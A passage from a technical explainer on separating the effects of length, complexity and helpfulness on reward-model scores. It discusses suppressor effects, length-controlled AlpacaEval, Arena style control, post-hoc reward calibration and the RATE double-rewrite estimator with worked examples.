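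A third attribute can also make the naive difference right by accident. Suppose length has no effect, complexity has an effect of −1 with $\varphi_{LC}=0.6$, and helpfulness has an effect of +1.5 with $\varphi_{LH}=0.4$. The proxy effects are −0.6 and +0.6, so the naive difference is zero, which is the true effect of length. Now suppose a researcher notices that long answers tend to be more helpful and compares only equally helpful answers. If complexity and helpfulness are related only through length, this removes the +0.6 and leaves an estimate of −0.6. Controlling for helpfulness has made the estimate worse, even though helpfulness does affect the reward.

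So correcting for one off-target attribute doesn't always bring an estimate closer to the truth. It is also hard to know when to stop correcting, because a fourth attribute, such as formatting or tone, could change the estimate again.

### Suppressor variables

Psychologists have long known about something close to cancellation. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable can be uncorrelated with an outcome and still improve predictions of it, because it is correlated with the other predictors. He called such variables suppressors, and later work extended the concept. Allison uses "suppressor effect" for any case where a coefficient grows after another variable is added to the regression, even though most analysts would expect it to shrink.

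In the cancellation example, length is a suppressor in Horst's sense. If only length and complexity affect the reward, complexity alone explains 64% of the variance in rewards. Adding length raises this to 100%, even though length is uncorrelated with reward.

However, length can act as a suppressor even if the reward model doesn't reward it. It may, in Horst's sense, only be removing irrelevant variation from another predictor. Suppose the model penalises complexity and ignores length, and that real complexity is unrelated to length, but annotators tend to overrate the complexity of long texts. A regression on their labels would give length a positive coefficient because it corrects for the annotators' mistake. The naive length difference would be zero, as in the cancellation example, but here zero would be the true effect of length. This is a realistic worry because HelpSteer2's annotators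 agreed less about complexity than about helpfulness or verbosity.

The interpretation also depends on why longer answers are more complex. If extra length itself brings in harder language, perhaps because the writer fills the space with technical detail, complexity is a mediator, and the true total effect of making answers longer is zero. Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation because the direct effect (here +0.6) and the effect through the mediator (here −0.6) have opposite signs. If instead experts' questions attract answers that are both long and complex, the kind of question links the two attributes, and lengthening an answer at the same complexity would raise its reward by 0.6.

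A researcher can't tell these explanations apart from the scores alone. *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect* (MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood, 2000) measures all three effects by how much a relationship changes when a third variable is added to the analysis. Mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be separated only on conceptual grounds. The researcher therefore has to know how the responses were produced or intervene on the text. Even in rewritten text, the effects of length and complexity can still cancel if the rewriter makes answers more complex whenever it makes them longer.

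### The formula on real responses

Reber and colleagues ran experiments that come close to testing the formula directly. They sorted responses into the four combinations of two yes/no attributes, then sampled from each group to create eleven datasets with correlations between the attributes ranging from 0 to 1. They kept both attributes balanced and the dataset size fixed, so only the correlation changed by design.

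In one experiment, a classifier that scores how positive a film review is served as the reward model. Because the classifier is very accurate, the experimenters made the plausible assumption that length has almost no effect on its scores. At a correlation of 0.6 between length and positive sentiment, the dataset had 3,659 long positive reviews, 914 short positive, 914 long negative and 3,659 short negative ones. As the correlation rose, the naive difference indicated a large effect of length, as the formula predicts for a model that rewards positive reviews.

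They also varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in 5,148 HelpSteer responses, which they scored with the reward model ArmoRM. The naive helpfulness difference rose with the correlation. By the formula, the slope is the effect of the off-target attribute, so complexity, or something that accompanies it, seems to raise ArmoRM's scores. If the model penalised complexity, the difference would have fallen as the correlation rose. Complexity itself may not be the cause, because complex responses may also differ in length or accuracy, and sampling on complexity also selects for those differences.

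In another of their tests, the naive difference made the typo penalty of the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 look like a penalty on responses that start with a vowel. Nobody would believe that result, but a penalty on long responses could be just as spurious, and few people would question it.

### Why high accuracy doesn't settle the matter

A model that responds to the wrong attribute can still choose the same response as the annotators in most preference pairs. If length and complexity have a correlation of 0.6 in a dataset, about 94% of random pairs that differ in both attributes contain a long, complex response and a short, simple one. A model that rewards brevity and a model that penalises complexity both choose the short, simple response in all of these pairs.

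Suppose the annotators always prefer the simpler response and don't care about length. On pairs that differ in complexity, a model that looks only at length, preferring short responses and choosing at random when lengths are equal, has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1+\varphi}{2},$$

which is 80% at a correlation of 0.6 and 95% at 0.9. Real pairs also differ in more important ways, such as correctness, which hides the mistake further. If both models choose correctly in the 80% of pairs where one answer is plainly better, and the remaining 20% differ in complexity as above, the brevity model scores 96% overall at a correlation of 0.6. The model that penalises complexity scores 100%. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the scores become about 87% and 90%, and a gap of that size could have many other causes.

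This test can fail to detect cancellation, however many pairs the developer collects. The model from the cancellation example, which rewards length by 0.6 and penalises complexity by 1, has the same expected accuracy as a model that penalises complexity by 1 and ignores length. Both score the simpler response higher in every pair that differs in complexity, because the length bonus is never big enough to outweigh the complexity penalty. Their rankings can differ only on pairs of equal complexity, where these annotators have no preference and any model is right half the time on average.

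## Can statistical controls separate the attributes?

Statistical controls can separate length, complexity and helpfulness if researchers have measured every attribute that matters and the data contain enough responses with unusual combinations of attributes, such as long but simple ones. In the cancellation example, comparing long and short responses of equal complexity gives the true length effect of 0.6 without anyone having to edit a response.

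Several well-known controls come from work on ranking language models fairly when human or automatic judges favour long answers. The same calculations work on reward-model scores.

### Comparing answers of equal length

The simplest control is stratification, which means splitting the responses into groups with the same value of the off-target attribute, comparing within each group and averaging the results. This requires no assumption about how length and reward are related, but every group needs enough responses.

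Researchers have tried to control for length on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the win rate that gives equal weight to answers longer than the baseline's and answers shorter than it. Asking a model to be concise or verbose then changed its win rate less, with a normalised standard deviation of 15% instead of about 25%. But the method was easy to cheat. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only strong answers of about the baseline's length, the win rate rose by 40.8 points. Presumably the few good answers made up most of one length group and so counted for almost half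 of the result.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) match lengths more closely in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference from the same band. They used it to check how much of the benefit of DPO training comes from longer answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, DPO made answers about 45% longer and raised the win rate by 8.3 points against the ordinary references and 7.0 points against the length-matched ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points, so most of the improvement remained after matching in both models. The matching is only rough, since a 390-word answer can still be compared with a 210-word one.

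### Regression on length and style

Matching on several attributes at once soon leaves very few responses in each group. A regression estimates all the effects together, for instance by fitting $R=c+\alpha A+\beta B+e$ to the whole dataset. This uses the data more efficiently, but the estimates are reliable only if the formula has roughly the right shape.

Dubois and colleagues chose regression for the official length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that the judge prefers model $m$ on instruction $x$ is

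$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m+\lambda_m\tanh\big(\Delta L/s\big)+\psi_m\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the general strength of the model and $\gamma_x$ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. $\Delta L$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the instructions with $\Delta L$ set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

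This control made the benchmark harder to influence through length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate had been 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. With the control, the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is likely but not certain, since the comparison covers 38 models and has a bootstrap p-value of 0.07.

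*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested answer length. The variation could be leftover length bias, or the model may write better answers at some lengths than at others.

Chatbot Arena has used a similar regression on its human votes since August 2024, when LMSYS posted the method. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the ordinary ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry regression with one strength coefficient per model. Style control adds terms for differences in style, so that the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ becomes

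$$\sigma\Big(\beta_a-\beta_b+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

The four style features $z_k$ are based on length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists. The length feature starts from the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum, which is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Length was the dominant style factor. With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

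The site, now called Arena, was still publishing a style-controlled text ranking in 2026, when the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that the downloadable copy lacked a recent model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking of search models went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to its text, vision, search and document rankings. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left in votes from ordinary chats, and the other corrects for the advantage a model has when the earlier turns of the conversation came from the same company's models. The regression also reweights votes so that models that appear often don't dominate. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the ranking code is public. Scale AI's *SEAL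 Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that controls for length, markdown and loading time.

Both regressions are meant to measure a model's strength with length held fixed. To find out whether the judge rewards length, one would look instead at $\lambda_m$ or the length coefficient $\gamma_k$, which are harder to interpret because the strength term accounts for a model's average quality but not for the quality of each answer. If a model writes its longest answers to the questions it knows most about, the length coefficient includes some of the reward for knowledge.

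The truncation attack exploits this weakness. When only the good answers are long, the regression can attribute the short answers' losses to their length and predict high win rates at equal length. The truncated GPT-4 answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2% by adding a weak penalty on large values of $\lambda_m$.

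### Subtracting a length curve from the reward

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, apply the idea directly to reward models. They assume that a reward is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias with LOWESS, a method that draws a smooth curve through a scatter plot. For each length, it fits a line to the rewards of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest ones the most weight, and then refits with less weight on outliers. If $m(\ell)$ is the height of the curve at length $\ell$, the corrected reward is

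$$r_{\text{cal}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-m(\ell(y)).$$

The correction needs no retraining and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor. Huang and colleagues combined the curve with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, which raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. A few models got worse, by about a point at most. In a separate test, the researchers used corrected rewards to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with using the original rewards, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and about 7 points for Gemma-2-9B.

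Unlike a fixed penalty, the curve adapts to each reward model's scale. For Eurus-RM-7b, requests for concise or verbose answers moved win rates by a normalised 37.8% with the penalty alone and 11.8% with the curve. The curve also reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length on RewardBench from 0.29 to 0.02. This drop is nearly automatic, though, because the method removes the average relationship between reward and length from the same responses used to measure the correlation.

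The important assumption is that the calibrated reward doesn't depend on length on average, which means that long answers in the dataset must be no better than short ones on average. If they are better, the curve includes some of the reward for quality, and subtracting the curve removes that reward along with the bias. *HelpSteer2*'s correlation of 0.08 between length and helpfulness suggests that the assumption can be nearly right for a broad mix of responses, but it would fail badly in a dataset where many short answers are incomplete.

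The correction can also leave a length effect in place, or create one, when complexity affects the score. In the cancellation example, long and short responses have the same average score, so the curve is flat and subtracting it leaves the 0.6 reward for padding unchanged. In the example of apparent brevity, the model penalises complexity and length has no effect, but long responses average 0.6 less than short ones. Subtracting the curve would raise long responses by 0.6 relative to short ones, so padding would earn a reward that it didn't earn before. Lamparth and colleagues therefore describe corrections that subtract a feature as associational, not causal.

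### When the data contain too few exceptions

No regression can separate the effects of helpfulness and complexity if every helpful answer is complex and every unhelpful one is simple. Similarly, preference data couldn't distinguish the rewards $L$, $C$ and $2L-C$ when length and complexity always matched. Overlap, the requirement that every combination of attributes occurs in the data, prevents this problem.

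A partial gap is less severe but easy to overlook. Suppose every helpful answer is complex, while unhelpful answers can be complex or simple. A researcher can then compare helpful and unhelpful answers only among the complex ones, and a regression assumes that helpfulness has the same effect among simple ones. The software reports a coefficient with or without the gap, so it is worth counting the responses in each combination of helpfulness and complexity before trusting the coefficient.

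Rare combinations make estimates imprecise. With two balanced attributes, a correlation of $\varphi$ multiplies the standard error of each effect by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}}$$

compared with uncorrelated attributes. At a correlation of 0.6 the standard error is 25% larger. At 0.98, only about 10 in 1,000 responses break the pattern, and the standard error is five times as large. It would take 25 times as much data to make up for this.

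By this measure, helpfulness and complexity should be fairly easy to separate in the HelpSteer ratings, because their correlations of 0.24 and 0.18 would increase the standard error by at most 3%. Helpfulness and correctness are much harder to separate. Their correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2 would nearly triple the standard error.

### Attributes that nobody measured

Controlling for complexity doesn't help if the real cause is an attribute the dataset doesn't label, such as accuracy or tone. One response is to control for as much of the text as possible, as Lin and colleagues do to estimate the isolated effect of an attribute.

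Let $W$ be the target attribute and $Z$ a numerical description of the rest of the response, such as a set of word categories or an embedding from a language model. The method fits two models. The first, $\hat g(W,Z)$, predicts the outcome, which here would be the reward. The second, $\hat p(Z)$, predicts the probability that a response has the attribute given everything else about it. For the average effect over the whole dataset, the estimator is

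$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat g(1,Z_i)-\hat g(0,Z_i)+\left(\frac{W_i}{\hat p(Z_i)}-\frac{1-W_i}{1-\hat p(Z_i)}\right)\big(R_i-\hat g(W_i,Z_i)\big)\right].$$

The first two terms predict each response's reward with and without the attribute and take the difference. The rest corrects for errors in those predictions, giving more weight to unusual responses. If responses with a certain description are long only 5% of the time, the error for a long one counts 20 times. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model that predicts reward or the model that predicts the attribute is correct. It protects against using the wrong formula in one of the models, but not against information missing from $Z$.

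Lin and colleagues first tested it on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes. They generated the vote counts from a known function of ten word categories plus noise, so they knew each category's true effect. They then estimated each effect while controlling for between two and nine of the other categories. The estimates moved closer to the truth as they added controls, because better predictions of the outcome affected the estimates more than worse overlap did.

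The second, more realistic test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether they had lost more than 5% of their weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. Lin and colleagues tried several ways of representing the posts, from simple word lists to embeddings. Nearly all the estimates had the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included zero as well as the true effect.

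A detailed embedding called MPNet nearly violated the overlap requirement because it made the choice of drug too predictable from the rest of the post. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved overlap and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. The problem would be worse for length, since a good enough description of a response will usually reveal whether it is long, which leaves few comparable responses. Using a less detailed description to keep more responses comparable leaves out possible causes.

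Lin and colleagues' sensitivity analysis helps with the first half of this problem. Since nobody can measure how much an unknown attribute matters, they removed known information and observed how much the estimate could change. They first dropped categories such as exercise and healing from their best-performing description of the Reddit posts. In a harsher test, they masked drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" in the posts. Even then, the omitted-variable bound around the estimate stayed above zero, so missing information of similar importance wouldn't reverse the sign, though random error still could. A researcher studying length could similarly drop correctness from the controls and check whether the length effect remains.

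### Controlling for length can remove helpfulness

Even with perfect overlap and complete labels, the analyst still has to choose what to hold fixed. Helpful content often takes more words, so comparing only answers of equal length can remove part of the difference between helpful and unhelpful ones.

Suppose a reward model counts relevant facts and pays nothing for padding. Let $H$ be 1 for helpful answers and 0 for unhelpful ones. Helpful answers contain one more fact on average, and every fact adds one unit of length:

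$$F=H+u,\qquad L=F+v,\qquad R=F.$$

Here $u$ is other variation in the number of facts and $v$ is variation in padding. Assume that both have the same variance and are unrelated to each other and to $H$. Helpful answers score 1 higher on average. But a regression of reward on helpfulness and length gives

$$R\approx 0.5H+0.5L.$$

Among equally helpful answers, half of the variation in length comes from facts and half from padding, so length gets a coefficient of 0.5 even though padding adds nothing to the score. The coefficient on helpfulness is only half of its total effect. A developer could easily mistake this result for a length bias and penalise length, which would lower the scores of answers for including facts.

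Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that something like this happens with GPT-4 as the judge. They divide an answer's quality into desirability, which covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which is the amount of information and usually grows with length. They measure information mass with conditional entropy. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Detailed answers beat the originals, and the originals beat concise ones. Pasting the same text three times also makes an answer look broken, so the repetition test doesn't isolate the effect of padding. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a judge that simply favors longer answers.

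Hu and colleagues also scored GPT-4's concise, original and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The researchers call this length bias, but by their own division it may instead reflect the extra information in the detailed answers. People in the study also preferred detail. Concise answers won 10.8% of human comparisons with the ordinary references, and detailed ones won 61.6%.

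Dubois and colleagues treat length as an "undesirable mediator" and estimate a controlled direct effect, which here is the effect of using one language model instead of another with answer length held fixed. If a better model wins partly because it includes more useful information, the length-controlled win rate may remove some of that advantage.

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled win rate because it disagrees with human judgments. For concise answers it was 35.2%, against the human figure of 10.8%. But the people were comparing short answers with much longer references, while the controlled rate estimates what would happen at equal length. A fairer comparison is with the human win rates against length-matched references:

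| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate, ordinary references | Human win rate, length-matched references | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Prompted for quality and detail | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

The average gap falls from about 16 points to 6, so much of the disagreement, but not all, comes from asking different questions. GPT-4's judgments against length-matched references were within about a point of the human judgments, so direct matching worked better than the regression here. Matching requires new reference answers, though, and their quality may change when GPT-4 has to write to a given length.

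### Which control suits which question

| Method | Question it answers | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-length comparison | Which of two similarly long answers does the judge prefer? | Both kinds of answer occur at each length, and the extra content of longer answers isn't of interest |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | How often would a model win if its answers matched the baseline's length? | The aim is to rank models and nobody is manipulating the lengths |
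| Arena style control | How strong is a model after adjusting for typical effects of length and markdown? | Style has similar effects across the votes in the ranking |
| Huang and colleagues' curve | How does a response score compared with others of its length? | Longer responses in the dataset are no better on average |
| Lin and colleagues' estimator | What is the effect of an attribute when the described parts of the text stay the same? | The description includes the main causes of the reward but doesn't reveal the target attribute |

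An imperfect control can be good enough for ranking language models, because it only has to make the ranking more accurate. Testing whether a reward model favours padding is harder, because the length coefficient must exclude the effect of anything that usually comes with length. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own analysis and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length properly. With human judges, such trials need many voters, but a reward model can score as many versions of the same answer as a researcher can write.

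## How do counterfactual rewrites separate the attributes?

To measure how length affects a reward model's scores, a researcher can take one response, have a language model write a longer or shorter version with the same content, and compare the scores. Both versions answer the same prompt and make the same points, so it doesn't matter that long answers elsewhere in the dataset tend to be more complex or helpful. But a language model that lengthens an answer often also corrects its spelling and tidies its formatting. RATE, a method that Reber and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, addresses this problem by rewriting every response twice.

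### The procedure

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It needs a set of prompts and responses, a reward model, and a language model to act as the rewriter, for which Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o. For length, the steps are:

1. Label each response as long ($W=1$) or short ($W=0$), for instance with a cut-off in characters. If nobody has labelled the attribute, a classifier can do it.
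2. Ask the rewriter for a version with the opposite value. The instruction is to make the answer longer (or shorter) and to change nothing else.
3. Ask the rewriter to turn that version back to the original value. The result is a double rewrite.
4. Score the rewrite and the double rewrite, and subtract the score of the short one from the score of the long one.
5. Average these differences over the long responses to get the ATT and over the short responses to get the ATU. Weight the two averages by group size to get the ATE.

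Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for the rewriter's version of response $y$ with attribute value $w$. The simpler method would stop after one rewrite and compare it with the original:

$$\hat\tau_i^{\text{single}}=(2w_i-1)\Big[R(x_i,y_i)-R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1-w_i)\big)\Big].$$

The factor $2w_i-1$ is 1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, so the result is always the long version's score minus the short version's.

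RATE replaces the original with the double rewrite:

$$\hat\tau_i^{\text{double}}=(2w_i-1)\Big[R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1-w_i),w_i)\big)-R\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1-w_i)\big)\Big].$$

The score of the original doesn't appear in the second formula. The original only supplies the content for the two texts that RATE compares.

Reber and colleagues needed trial and error to get usable rewrites. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it, so for some datasets they added an instruction to rewrite questions without answering them. Language models with safety training also did not readily make a text less helpful. The researchers recommend reading samples and revising the instruction until the rewrites look right. The instruction's wording also defines the attribute. "Longer" doesn't specify how much longer, so the measured effect of length is the effect of whatever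 GPT-4o does when asked for a longer answer.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. The rewrites don't depend on the reward model, so a researcher can pay for them once and score them with many models. RATE also works for judges that compare two responses instead of scoring each one, because the judge can compare the rewrite with the double rewrite.

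### One answer, three versions

An example from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations from Reddit, shows how much the choice of formula can matter. Someone asks why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. The original answer is short, so GPT-4o lengthens it and then shortens the longer version. The reward model ArmoRM scores all three versions.

| Version | Approximate length | Reward |
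|---|---|---|
| Original (short) | 70 words | 0.113 |
| Rewrite (long) | 120 words | 0.127 |
| Double rewrite (short) | 55 words | 0.138 |

The single-rewrite difference is 0.127 − 0.113, or about +0.013 from the unrounded values, so ArmoRM seems to reward length. The double-rewrite difference is 0.127 − 0.138 = −0.011, so ArmoRM seems to score the shorter answer higher.

The original contains a garbled clause about how nerves resist the stretch, and GPT-4o repaired it while lengthening the answer. The single-rewrite comparison counts any reward for that repair as a reward for length. In the double-rewrite comparison, both texts have the repaired clause. This one answer proves little, though, because the double rewrite also dropped a leftover link that the first rewrite had kept, and it came out shorter than the original. RATE relies on such accidental differences averaging out over thousands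 of responses.

Reber and colleagues also report the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from the same experiment. The longer version scores higher in all eight single-rewrite comparisons, by 0.019 on average. In the double-rewrite comparisons, it scores higher five times and lower three times, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's length effect, but the gap between the two averages has the same source as in the stretching example. On the full dataset, the two methods also gave substantially different estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU.

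### What a single rewrite gets wrong

GPT-4o has habits that show up in most of its rewrites. It produces well-formatted text in a slightly formal tone, and when Reber and colleagues asked it to shorten a film review, it also removed stray HTML tags. Suppose that these habits raise the reward by $g_1$ on average for responses that have the attribute and by $g_0$ for responses that lack it. If this gain simply adds to the effect of the attribute, then

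$$\text{single-rewrite ATT}=\text{ATT}-g_1,\qquad \text{single-rewrite ATU}=\text{ATU}+g_0.$$

The signs differ because the tidier text lacks the attribute in the ATT and has it in the ATU. If length has no effect and tidying adds 0.02 to every score, the single-rewrite ATT is −0.02 and the ATU is +0.02. Trimming long answers and extending short ones would both seem to raise the score, and a researcher could easily conclude that medium-length answers score best.

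The two errors cancel in the ATE only if they have the same weight. When half the responses are long, the ATE in this example is zero, which is correct. When 70% are short, it is 0.7 × 0.02 − 0.3 × 0.02 = +0.008. The errors also fail to cancel if responses in one group need more tidying than those in the other, which is likely when, for example, people in a hurry wrote the short answers.

For any response, switching from the single-rewrite to the double-rewrite difference changes the result by exactly the score gap between the original and the double rewrite. Those two texts are meant to have the same attribute value, so with a perfect rewriter the gap would average zero. Reber and colleagues credit the statistician Nikolaos Ignatiadis with suggesting double rewrites as a check on whether the rewrites were counterfactual, and RATE also uses them as a correction.

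### Why the errors cancel

To prove that the correction works, Reber and colleagues divide a response's attributes into three parts, $Y=Y(W,Z,\xi)$. $W$ is the target attribute. $Z$ covers the off-target attributes that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic and the language. $\xi$ covers the off-target attributes that rewriting may change, such as grammar and punctuation. Nobody has to list the attributes in $Z$ or $\xi$, which is a big advantage over regression, which needs every important attribute in the data.

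The proof needs two assumptions. One is that the reward is a sum in which $\xi$ has its own term:

$$R\big(X,Y(W,Z,\xi)\big)=R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z)+R_\xi(X,\xi).$$

The other assumption is that every rewrite draws a new value $\tilde\xi$ from the same distribution, $P_{\text{Re}}$, which describes the rewriter's tendencies and can't depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must tidy a text as much when it shortens it as when it lengthens it.

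Theorem 4.1 in the conference paper then says that the RATE estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased and consistent, meaning that they are right on average and converge to the true values as the dataset grows. For a long response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $\tilde\xi$ from the rewrite and $\tilde\xi'$ from the double rewrite, the expected difference is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1))-R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0))\big]\\
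&\quad=R_{W,Z}(x,1,z)+\mathbb{E}\,R_\xi(x,\tilde\xi')-R_{W,Z}(x,0,z)-\mathbb{E}\,R_\xi(x,\tilde\xi)\\
&\quad=R_{W,Z}(x,1,z)-R_{W,Z}(x,0,z)\\
&\quad=R(x,y(1))-R(x,y(0)).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses both assumptions to split each reward into parts. The two $R_\xi$ terms cancel because $\tilde\xi$ and $\tilde\xi'$ come from the same distribution. The last line holds because the perfect counterfactuals $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ share the original's $\xi$, so adding the reward from $\xi$ to both leaves their difference unchanged. Averaging over all long responses gives the ATT, and the same steps for short responses give the ATU. The ATE is the weighted average of the two.

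The assumptions allow the effect of length to vary with the topic, because $W$ and $Z$ share a term, but not with anything in $\xi$. Suppose a reward model penalises long answers only when they lack paragraph breaks. If GPT-4o adds breaks to every rewrite, both versions will have them and RATE will find no penalty, even though long answers without them in the original data do lose reward. When additivity fails, RATE measures the effect of length in text that reads like GPT-4o's. That may be what a developer wants if the policy writes in a similar style, but it is less useful for messy human writing.

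The assumption about direction is probably more fragile, since adding words and removing them are different tasks. If GPT-4o tends to add headings when it lengthens a text and remove them when it shortens one, the estimate still includes the effect of headings.

### Typos and opening vowels

Reber and colleagues tested the method in three experiments. In one, they measured how starting with a vowel affects the scores of film reviews from the IMDB dataset. The true effect should be close to zero, because a sensible reward model shouldn't score a review on its first letter. They added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

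The naive difference is misleading here because only the vowel reviews have typos. A single rewrite doesn't fix this, since GPT-4o tends to correct typos when it changes the opening. In one example from Reber and colleagues, the original scores −7.6, while the rewrite and the double rewrite both score −5.6. The single-rewrite difference is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which looks like a heavy penalty on opening vowels, but the double-rewrite difference is zero. If half the reviews opened with a vowel and behaved like this one, and rewriting didn't change the scores of the other half, the single-rewrite ATE would be −1.0.

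The correction works even when GPT-4o doesn't fix every typo. In another of the printed reviews, both the rewrite and the double rewrite fixed the typos in the opening sentence but left the rest of the text full of them. ArmoRM scored the original 0.052 and both rewrites 0.062. The remaining typos lower both rewrites' scores, so their effect cancels in the comparison, as does the effect of the fixed typos. For three more reviews with typos, ArmoRM's scores give an average single-rewrite difference of −0.021 and an average double-rewrite difference of less than 0.001.

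This experiment shows why the second rewrite is needed, but it is a favourable test of the method. Changing whether a review starts with a vowel is a small edit, and there is no obvious reason for GPT-4o to fix more typos in one direction than in the other. When it changes length, complexity or helpfulness, its edits could differ between the two directions in more ways.

### Length and sentiment

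In the second experiment, Reber and colleagues used a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward model and assumed that length had almost no effect on its scores. Across the eleven datasets, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%, and the share of negative reviews that were long fell from 50% to zero. They give the size of each dataset as 9,374 reviews, but the group sizes they list add up to about 9,148, probably because they dropped reviews longer than 512 tokens.

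The naive difference grew with the correlation, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout. This is good evidence that the length rewrites did not change sentiment. If GPT-4o had made reviews more enthusiastic whenever it lengthened them, a sentiment classifier would have detected the change, and RATE's estimate would have shown a length effect even in the dataset with no correlation.

The experiment is less informative about the second rewrite. A sentiment classifier's scores probably depend little on punctuation or formatting, so the rewriter's habits should affect them much less than they affect the scores of a model trained to judge quality.

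### Helpfulness and complexity

The third experiment used ArmoRM and 5,148 HelpSteer responses per dataset, with helpfulness as the target attribute. In the first dataset, half of the complex responses were helpful. In the last, all of the complex responses were helpful and none of the simple ones were. As the correlation between complexity and helpfulness rose, the naive difference changed, but RATE's estimate stayed roughly the same.

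Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, so this experiment can only check whether RATE's estimate stays stable as the correlation between helpfulness and complexity changes. This is a reasonable check because both attributes remained balanced in every dataset. The true average effect should therefore have changed little, and an estimate that rose with the correlation would be picking up the effect of complexity from the data. But a stable estimate could still be wrong if GPT-4o made every response more complex whenever it made it more helpful, because RATE would then include the same extra effect of complexity at every correlation. Reber and colleagues take the stability as evidence that the rewrites don't change the off-target attribute, but the experiment can't show that without a known true effect.

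Helpfulness is also harder to restore than length. One HelpSteer prompt asks for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response lists five, with artists and chart positions. GPT-4o's unhelpful version is a single sentence that announces some songs without naming any. When asked to make that version helpful again, GPT-4o wrote a friendlier sentence that still names no songs. It had only the unhelpful version to work from, because Reber and colleagues didn't show it the prompt. ArmoRM scored the original 0.102, the unhelpful version 0.059 and the second rewrite 0.068, so the single-rewrite difference is 0.043 and the double-rewrite difference is 0.009.

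In this case the single rewrite is probably closer to the truth. The list of songs made the original helpful, but RATE treats its loss as an error to cancel. The same thing happens in other examples. Across seven helpful responses from a random sample printed by Reber and colleagues, the single-rewrite score differences average 0.038, while the double-rewrite differences average almost exactly zero. Seven responses aren't enough for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that RATE can understate the effect of helpfulness in responses that are already helpful. The ATU should be less affected, because making an unhelpful answer helpful and then unhelpful again doesn't require the rewriter to recover lost facts.

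### When the data contain no exceptions

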